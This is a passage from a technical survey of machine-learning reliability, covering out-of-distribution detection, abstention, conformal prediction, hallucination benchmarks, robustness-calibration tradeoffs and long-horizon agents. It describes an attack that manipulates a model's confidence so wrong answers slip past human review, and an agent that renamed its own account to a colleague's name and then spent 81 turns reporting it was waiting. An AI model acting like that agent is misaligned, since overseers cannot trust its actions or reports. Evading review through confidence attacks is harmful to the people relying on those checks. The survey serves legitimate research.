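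Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also got through. They also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. More than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a different dataset for the same task, passed as familiar. Many of those examples may not have needed a flag, because only the sentences were different, not the task.

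Another approach is to measure distance in the model's internal representation. Just before its final layer, a network turns each input into a list of numbers, or features, which we can write as h(x). The developer runs the training data through the network and records the average features μ_c for each class c, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary within a class. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input is

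d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

which is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to the usual spread. Suppose that there are two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An input that is 4 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 16. If it is 4 units away on the second feature instead, the distance is only 0.64, because a difference of that size is normal there.

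Distance-based detection fails if the network never learned features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented the dogs much like cats, and the AUROC for detecting them was 0.537, close to chance. Even when the network has learned useful features, the distance also depends on many irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar data, and a choice that suited one dataset made detection worse on others.

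Larger models learn more features, which helps them recognise unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues estimated how much error would remain by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a real detector doesn't have. For one of the largest image models they tested, this classifier still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest dataset. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

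A third idea is to train a generative model, which learns how probable different inputs are, and flag any input with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. It needed an average of 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Two other types of generative model had the same problem.

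An input can have a high likelihood under a model and still be unlike the training data. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. But anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin, because almost every sequence this coin produces has about 600 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, instead of whether it is high. This test worked in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

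Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. To judge whether an input came from a different distribution, a detector needs the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which compares how likely the input is under that distribution with how likely it is under the original one. A generative model supplies only p(x). In their example, the familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the unfamiliar data have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −3 and 3 the same density, although 3 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far to the left assigns lower density to larger numbers, which happens to be the correct order here, and its AUROC is about 0.92.

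If developers know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect, they can add an "anything else" class and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as "anything else" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. The method works for problems that developers have anticipated, so a hospital could use it for children's X-rays, but it is much less promising for a self-driving car.

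### Answering only above a threshold

Selective prediction uses a confidence threshold to catch likely errors, whether or not the input is familiar. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) writes it as

R_D(τ) = P_D[ the answer is wrong | the model answers at threshold τ ],

where D is the distribution of the data, so the same threshold can give a different risk after a shift. The following table uses 1,000 invented answers, 100 of them wrong.

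| The model answers if its confidence is | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| At least 80% | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| At least 95% | 50% | 10 | 2% |

The best threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model should answer when p is greater than 1 − c. If an error is 20 times as bad as asking a person, the threshold is 95%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. It also cites a 2017 experiment in which an ImageNet classifier that answered 60% of the time had an error rate of 2%, counting an answer as right if the true label was among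 the classifier's top five.

Another way to judge such a system is to measure the combined accuracy of the model and the person. Tran and colleagues did this by assuming that an expert correctly answers every case the model passes on. With the 80% threshold in the table, only the model's 40 errors would remain, so the combined accuracy would be 96%. Real experts make mistakes, so 96% is an upper limit.

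### Abstention when accuracy collapses

Declining to answer after a shift works only if confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods of estimating uncertainty on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They degraded the test images in five steps, and by the last step the classifiers' accuracy had fallen from about 78% to below 25%. For every method except the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones stayed almost constant. Abstention also improved accuracy by more as the images got worse.

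A steady AUROC means that abstention can still help after a shift that ruins accuracy, but selective risk can still rise. Suppose a threshold lets through 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, both before and after the shift (these shares are invented). At 78.5% accuracy, the model answers 67% of the time and 6% of those answers are wrong. At 25% accuracy, it answers 35% of the time and 43% of those answers are wrong. That is much better than the 75% error rate without abstention, but far worse than the 6% a user might have expected. Bringing the risk back down requires a higher threshold, and choosing it takes labelled examples from the new setting.

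The result also may not hold for other data. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the ranking got worse along with accuracy. They suggest that ImageNet's much wider range of training images may explain the difference, but they also used a different network for each dataset, so the cause isn't certain. Blurred or noisy photographs still show classes that the model knows, so the experiment provides little evidence about unknown classes.

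The benchmark also shows that using one score for both decisions works poorly. The Mahalanobis distance was the best at detecting slightly degraded images but couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images. The researchers had tuned it on images with that level of damage, and its lead in detection disappeared at the next level up. Some methods try to separate uncertainty due to ambiguous inputs from uncertainty due to gaps in what the model has learned. In all 12 methods that allowed this split, the two estimates were strongly correlated (with rank correlations of at least 0.78), so they largely measured the same thing.

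### Conformal prediction

A model that abstains gives the user no candidate answers. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of them and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

The developer starts with n labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each one, they compute a score that is high when the model did badly, such as

s_i = 1 − (the model's probability for the right answer).

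They choose an acceptable failure rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff s* is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input, the set C(x) contains every answer whose score would be s* or less. The guarantee is

P( y is in C(x) ) ≥ 1 − α.

For example, with 99 examples and an α of 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. If the new case is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. This may be one answer on an easy input and several on a hard one. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be larger.

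The guarantee holds on average over all inputs. Suppose the model returns a single answer for 70% of inputs and a long list that always includes the right answer for the other 30%. The model's outputs can then contain the right answer 90% of the time even though one in seven of the single answers is wrong. A hospital that chose a 10% error rate and acted automatically on the single answers would get about 14% of those cases wrong.

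The argument also assumes that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent examples from one distribution meet this condition. After a distribution shift, the new score may be more likely to land near the top of the ranking, and the guarantee no longer applies.

In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift, using the density ratio w(x). Instead of counting every old example equally, their method gives example i the weight

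w(x_i) / ( w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x) ),

where x is the new input. The cutoff is then the score at which the weights of the sorted examples add up to 1 − α. In the earlier comparison of X-rays from the NIH and Stanford, front-entry scans had a density ratio of 2.2 and back-entry scans one of 0.26, so each front-entry scan would count more than eight times as much. If the model does worse on front-entry scans, the cutoff rises and the sets get larger.

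The new input also has a weight, w(x) divided by the same sum. If this weight is greater than α, the weights of the old examples add up to less than 1 − α, and the set has to include every possible answer. In effect, the method abstains because the new input is too unlike the examples. The correction has the usual weaknesses of density ratios, and the guarantee is exact only if the developer knows the true ratio.

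*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that a shift can make the predicted ranges too wide to support a decision even when their guarantee is valid, so the system still needs a way to abstain. It suggests building on conformal risk control, a 2024 extension of conformal prediction that limits the average of other kinds of loss. With a loss that counts both errors and abstentions, the method could connect conformal prediction to selective prediction.

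### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing that it doesn't know, but whether it does depends heavily on its training. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that early language models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while larger models with more training to follow instructions were much more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers often missed the errors. The models they studied are now old, but the incentive to guess remains.

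In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. The researchers argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach it to say when it doesn't know. But developers choose and improve models using benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones the team examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

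Under this kind of grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than abstaining unless p is 0. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

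which is above 0 only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right should expect −0.6 points from answering, and one with an 80% chance should expect 0.2.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested how grading affects a simple safeguard. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged that the answers disagreed. The table shows the model's accuracy and its average score when one point is deducted for each error.

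| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut this share from 28% to 9% but lowered accuracy by 10 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four models.

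When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive because they had changed the safeguard for that case so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Their scoring also treats all errors alike, although a wrong capacity limit for a lift is worse than a wrong acronym. It does not account for hedged answers such as "probably in autumn".

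Incentives may not be the whole explanation either. When the question included a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points for each error, all four models abstained more but still scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. Perhaps they kept guessing because they had never been trained under such rules. But overconfidence would produce the same result, since a model that overestimates its chance of being right will answer too often under any penalty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. That is true, but a model can only do this well if its uncertainty predicts its errors well.

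### Measuring how often models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis has built a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of each, the index is

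100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

and the hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, 10 partially and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 20. Its accuracy is 50%, its index is 30 and its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%. A second model that answers 30 correctly and declines the other 70 has a hallucination rate of 0. Its index is also 30, because the first model's 20 additional correct answers are offset by its 20 incorrect ones.

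When the benchmark came out in November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% but a lower hallucination rate, 26%. Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with a score of only 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36.

Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Even the most accurate model on the list therefore has a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, meaning that it gives wrong answers to more than half of the 21% of questions it fails to answer correctly. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a similar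 rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

Google's Gemini 4 models guess much less. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the list. (In late October, Artificial Analysis reported 11% for Carbon at high effort, so the effort setting may matter.) The next lowest, at 8%, is LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that is unlikely to know much. A low rate shows that a model rarely guesses wrong, but not how often it can help.

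The formulas imply that Carbon's accuracy is at most about 66%. The three highest scores all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of these is 64. With its hallucination rate of 4%, Carbon would beat that score and enter the top three if its accuracy were any higher. Its accuracy is therefore at least 13 percentage points below Fable 5.2's best.

Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. The index deducts one point for each wrong answer, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the index deducted three points per error, Fable 5.2's 79% accuracy and 12% error rate would give it a score of 43, and Carbon would overtake it with an accuracy of only about 50%. At nine points per error, Fable 5.2 would score −29, although it might guess less if its instructions stated the penalty.

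## How improving one property affects the others

Improving one property doesn't necessarily improve the others. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, for example, the most accurate model guesses far more often than the model that guesses least. Some methods that improve one property also make another worse.

### Five properties in 500 image classifiers

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, measured five properties of more than 500 image classifiers, including robustness to attack, which Plex had left out. The classifiers identified animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite images or tumours in tissue samples. Each property has a score for which higher is better:

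- Accuracy is the share of right answers on the original distribution.
- Shift robustness is accuracy on shifted data divided by original accuracy, averaged over three shifts.
- Attack robustness is accuracy under attack divided by original accuracy, when each colour value may change by up to 3/255.
- Calibration is 1 minus twice the average ECE on original and shifted data.
- OOD detection is the average AUROC of four detectors.

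Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average from its models' scores. For each pair of properties, they then calculated R², the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Most values were below 0.2. The main exception was that models more robust to shift were also better calibrated on all three tasks, mostly because of the fine-tuned models. More accurate models were slightly less robust to attack.

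These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. On the wildlife and satellite images, models that were more accurate before a shift were also more accurate after it. Dividing by original accuracy removes much of this relation from the shift score.

Subtracting the group averages also hides some joint gains. If pretraining raised both calibration and shift robustness by 0.1 in every model, the subtraction would remove both gains from the correlation. The low R² values therefore apply to a choice between models with similar training, where a good score on one property is a weak predictor of the others.

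Some training methods did raise several scores at once. Combining the outputs of up to five models improved everything except OOD detection. The best of these ensembles beat the best ordinary model by 0.12 on the average of the five scores. Heavier data augmentation gained about 0.08 and improved everything except accuracy. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model also gained about 0.08, with its largest effects on shift robustness and OOD detection in the wildlife photographs. Extra unlabelled images helped too, but the best way to use them differed between tasks. (Comparing only the best model in each group favours groups with many models, so the exact gains are uncertain.)

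Other methods each improved only one property. Temperature scaling improved calibration, and adversarial training was the only method that consistently improved robustness to attacks. Training for the worst group and similar methods were designed to improve robustness to distribution shift, but they didn't do so reliably.

### What weak correlations imply

Accuracy predicts calibration poorly, with an R² below 0.2, so it is risky to measure accuracy and skip the calibration test. Corso and colleagues connect this to underspecification, since training that determines one property leaves the others free to vary.

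Weak correlations also count against the idea that all five properties have one underlying cause. Suppose that a hidden factor g, perhaps the general quality of what a model has learned, affects every property equally. After rescaling, each score is

score = c · g + (influences specific to that property).

The correlation between any two scores is then c², so R² is c⁴. If R² is 0.2, c² is about 0.45, and the hidden factor explains 45% of the variation in each property. If R² is 0.05, the factor explains 22%. So a shared cause could matter a good deal, but more than half of the variation would have other causes. A single factor that helps every property also can't explain why more accurate models were less robust to attack.

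### Adversarial training and natural shift

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. These are features that accompany the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it, such as water behind a waterbird. Some researchers had blamed spurious features for models' vulnerability to adversarial attacks, so they might have expected adversarial training to reduce this reliance.

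A model with two inputs shows the mechanism. (The numbers are invented.) The right answer is always x₁. In the training data, a spurious feature x₂ always equals x₁. The model computes

output = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂.

It fits the training data perfectly with weights of 1 and 0, which ignore the spurious feature, or with weights of ½ and ½. Now let an opponent change the inputs by a total Euclidean length of r. The most they can move the output is

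r · √(a₁² + a₂²),

which is r for the first model and 0.71r for the second. Adversarial training prefers the second model because the opponent has to split the change between two features. But if x₂ drops to 0 after a shift, the second model's output is only half of what it should be, while the first model is still right.

The result depends on how the attack is limited. If the opponent can change each feature by up to r, it can move the output by up to r·(|a₁| + |a₂|), which is r for both models. Adversarial training then favors the spurious feature only if that feature has a larger scale. For example, if x₂ were always three times x₁, a model could use x₂ alone with a weight of ⅓, and the opponent could move its output by only r/3.

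Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to each network's accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual places and positions, their accuracy fell by more than this proportion. Corruption degrades both the object and its background, whereas ObjectNet puts objects against backgrounds where they don't usually appear.

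In another test, the researchers placed objects on new backgrounds, taken either from photographs of the same class or from random photographs. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one with the strongest Euclidean adversarial training. Nine of the ten networks trained against Euclidean attacks depended on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, as did five of the ten trained against attacks that limit the change to each colour value.

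The harm is therefore specific to shifts that break spurious correlations. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and on newly collected ones, where the usual backgrounds probably remained.

A spurious feature can make a model look more secure against adversarial attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the colour hinted at the class. The stronger the link between colour and class in training, the more accurate the model was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A test on familiar data would therefore have given higher scores to a model that relied on the tints, although that reliance fails once the tints change.

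### Adversarial training and confidence

Adversarial training can also damage calibration. Croce and colleagues measured an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 among CIFAR-10 models trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, compared with 0.04 for a model with ordinary training. One robust model reached 0.70. Nearly all the robust models were underconfident. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the gap in ECE between robust and ordinary models but did not close it.

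Models trained against Euclidean attacks were sometimes better calibrated than the ordinary model, but this advantage disappeared after temperature scaling. OOD detection got worse when models were trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each colour value, and stayed about the same when the attacks had a Euclidean limit.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, offer an explanation for the underconfidence. Consider a problem with two classes, where z is the true probability of the first class for some input. Ordinary training favours a stated probability of z. Suppose that an opponent can move the model's stated probability by β in either direction. Adversarial training then favours

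α = z − β(2z − 1).

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, α is 0.82. The model makes less confident predictions because training penalises it heavily when an attack makes it confident in the wrong class. The formula assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between the model and the attacker, so it is more useful for explaining this effect than for predicting it.

### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answers, which a test that only counts wrong answers would miss. Ledda and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that lowers a model's confidence in its right answers and raises it in its wrong ones. Suppose a person reviews every scan for which a model's confidence is below 80%. The model is right about one scan with 90% confidence and wrong about another with 60%, so the person reviews only the wrong answer. After the attack,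 the model's confidence is 70% for the right answer and 85% for the wrong one, so the person reviews only the right answer and the wrong one gets through.

This opponent has to know which answers are right, but cruder attacks don't require that. Someone could lower a model's confidence on every input to overwhelm the reviewers, or raise it on every input so that nothing gets reviewed.

Adversarial training is meant to protect a model's answers, but it also gives some protection to its confidence estimates. Ledda and colleagues attacked the confidence of 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest robust accuracy was underconfident by about 27 percentage points before the attack, and still underconfident by 19 points when they tried to raise its confidence. The ImageNet networks held up less well, and four of the eight became overconfident, one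 by 28 points.

Part of this protection comes from the underconfidence, because an attack has to close the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy before it can make the model overconfident. Correcting the underconfidence with temperature scaling will probably remove some of this protection.

High robust accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model can still recognise unfamiliar images under attack. Ledda and colleagues altered images of unknown classes to make two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks more confident about them. Before the attack, both networks detected these images with an AUROC of 0.84. The attack lowered this to 0.67 for the network with 71% robust accuracy and to 0.35 for the one with 64%, which means the second network usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than images of known classes. The researchers didn't run the same tests on undefended networks,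 so it's hard to say how much adversarial training helped. In their earlier work, though, small changes to unfamiliar images could make an undefended network more certain about them than about any familiar image.

### Using calibration to combine two models

Calibration can improve accuracy under natural shift. Developers often have to choose between a standard model, which is more accurate on the original data, and a robust one, which is more accurate on shifted data. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) combines the two. The method sets each model's temperature so that its average confidence matches its accuracy on the original data, then averages the two models' probabilities. It needs no shifted data. The table gives average accuracy over 11 natural shifts.

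| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble does better than either model in both columns, at the cost of running two models.

Calibration matters in an ensemble because an overconfident model can outweigh a better one. Suppose that, for a photo of a camel in a field, the standard model gives "cow" a probability of 99%, while the robust model gives "camel" 80%. The average probability for "cow" is about 60%, so the ensemble is wrong. If calibration lowers the standard model's 99% to 70%, the average for "cow" falls to 45% and the ensemble answers "camel". Over all 14 datasets in the study, calibrating the models before combining them raised the ensemble's accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%.

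Both models were less well calibrated on shifted data. The standard model's average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.016 on original data to 0.113 on shifted data, and the robust model's rose from 0.023 to 0.068. The ensemble can still work because the more reliable model only has to determine the output in most of the cases where the two disagree.

The ensembles did less well on three datasets where a spurious feature that used to indicate the right answer now indicates a wrong one. The published averages imply an accuracy of about 75% for the ensembles, compared with 83% for the robust models and 61% for the standard ones. If a developer expects such a reversal, the robust model alone is a better choice than the ensemble.

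### What researchers have tested on language models

Most of these results come from image classifiers. The study of calibrated ensembles also included two text datasets, both with reversed links, and the ensembles did worse than the robust models on each.

As described earlier, when Finlay and colleagues trained language models only to get maths problems right, the models became more accurate, but their stated confidence became almost useless for ranking answers.

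Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that errors under attack and overconfidence about ambiguous questions come from a single failure. In their view, a model whose answer changes when someone slightly alters the question ought to be uncertain, and the failure is that it isn't. They measure this for an input x with

SUA(x) = S(x) − λ · H(x).

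The sensitivity S(x) is the average change in the model's output probabilities when the input changes slightly. H(x) is the entropy of those probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many answers. The constant λ sets how much uncertainty should go with a given amount of change. In one example, a standard model has a sensitivity of 0.34 to a small typing change in a question about the capital of France, but an entropy of 0.02. With λ equal to 1, the score is 0.32. A high score means the model is much less stable than its confidence suggests.

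They also trained models to keep this score low and compared them with other approaches. These are the results for question answering.

| Training or correction | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.2% | 61.8% | 0.142 |
| Adversarial training | 73.1% | 69.8% | 0.157 |
| Temperature scaling | 74.2% | 61.8% | 0.071 |
| Sensitivity-uncertainty training | 74.8% | 73.1% | 0.058 |

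Adversarial training made answers more robust but worsened calibration on all three language tasks in the study, as it has with many image models. The new training improved both robustness and calibration on all three tasks.

This is weaker evidence for a single failure than it looks. The new training has one term that rewards stable answers and another that penalises instability that isn't reflected in the model's uncertainty. Removing the first term lowered accuracy on altered questions from 73.1% to 68.1%, but raised ECE only from 0.058 to 0.063. Temperature scaling halved the standard model's ECE without making its answers more stable. Both results suggest that unstable answers and poor calibration are at least partly separate problems.

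The paper also doesn't name the models or datasets in its experiments, so the figures are hard to check. It claims to prove that a low score limits the error rate under the worst change to the input, but the proof replaces the largest change in the model's output with the average change. The average can be much smaller, so the limit does not follow.

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026) tested ten open language models on five sets of questions. Their Composite Reliability Score combines calibration, robustness to altered questions, and how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones.

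In Salla and colleagues' results, the models with the best calibration were also the best at detecting their own errors, with an R² of about 0.99 between average ECE and error-detection AUROC across the ten models. The apparent conflict with the image results may come from the different comparisons the two studies make. Salla and colleagues compared models that differ widely in size and training, and larger, newer models may be better on both measures. Corso and colleagues removed differences between training methods before looking for correlations. A similar analysis of language models would need many versions of the same model.

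### How an average can hide a failing property

Corso et al. and Salla et al. each average their separate scores into one. Here are two invented models with the five scores Corso et al. use.

| | Accuracy | Shift robustness | Attack robustness | Calibration | OOD detection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

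Models A and B have equal averages, but under attack Model A gets 64% of inputs right and Model B gets 14%. Model B might suit a laboratory where nobody can tamper with the images, but it would work very poorly as a spam filter because spammers deliberately alter their messages to avoid detection.

The scales can also hide failures. An OOD detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, so it still adds 0.1 to this average. Salla and colleagues avoid that problem by rescaling AUROC so that chance scores 0. But they score calibration relative to the worst model in the study, so that model, here Falcon-7B, always gets 0. If they had left Falcon-7B out, LLaMA-3-7B would have scored 0 with the same calibration.

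Falcon-7B scores 0.00 for calibration, 0.51 for robustness and 0.41 for uncertainty, yet its published total is 0.52. The total is the average of these scores, so it should be 0.31. The totals for LLaMA-3-7B and Mistral-7B are also too high. Mistral-7B's should be 0.58 instead of 0.63, which moves it from the tier that Salla and colleagues consider suitable for use with human oversight to the one they consider unsuitable for safety-critical work. The calibration scores don't match the published ECEs either. By the paper's formula, the best model should score 0.50, given its ECE of 0.031 and Falcon-7B's 0.062, but the table lists 0.91. Readers could find these errors only because the paper printed the separate scores.

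Salla and colleagues tried two other sets of weights and got the same top three and bottom three models. This is expected when the properties rise and fall together, as they do in these ten models, but it doesn't show that the choice of weights would matter as little for a model like Model B. Corso and colleagues recommend choosing weights to suit the application. In any weighted average, however, a high score on one property can make up for a failure on another. Setting a separate minimum for each property prevents this. For example, a minimum of 0.5 for attack robustness would reject Model B regardless of its other scores.

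## Agents that act over many steps

Most of the tests so far score single answers. An agent works in a loop. The model reads information, takes an action such as clicking a button or running a command, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or runs out of time. Each action changes what the model reads next, so one error can affect everything that follows.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download it and start a server. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up. It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would have left the wrong name on the account.

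### Compounding and recovery

Suppose a task takes N steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is p^N. For 100 steps with p = 0.99, that is about 37%. The formula is the same as for pass^k, with steps in place of attempts.

Under these assumptions, a small improvement in p lets an agent finish much longer tasks. An agent with p = 0.99 has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and raising p to 0.999 extends that to about 690 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument against the view that progress on short tests has slowed too much to matter.

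The formula does not account for agents repairing their errors. Wang and colleagues describe a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error the agent could still fix) or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r or goes beyond repair with probability b. The table shows the chance that a run is clean after 100 steps, with b set to 0.05.

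| Chance of an error per step (q) | No recovery (r = 0) | Recovery (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 83% |
| 3% | 5% | 58% |

With these values, the agent repairs five in six errors before they do permanent damage, since 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05) is 0.83. An agent that errs on 3% of steps and repairs most of its errors does better than one that errs on 1% and repairs none.

This model still assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout a run, which may be wrong. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) points out that an early mistake changes the distribution of situations in which the agent makes its later decisions. An agent can therefore cause its own distribution shift. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The models made more errors when their own earlier errors were in the context. Larger models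 were no less prone to this, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

A developer can reset a test database, but some errors, such as sending a message by mistake, can't be undone. Retrying an action can also do damage. If a connection drops just after a payment goes through, the agent receives no confirmation and may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, attaching a unique key to each request, so the receiving system could ignore repeats, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

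### How success falls with task length

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) tested whether agents have a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. It used data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long tasks take people and how often agents complete them. If the chance of failure is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The data fitted this pattern fairly well, which Ord took as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

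In February 2026, Ord changed this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of the data had used a more general formula for the success rate on tasks of length t:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The constant λ sets the overall scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimate of k was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

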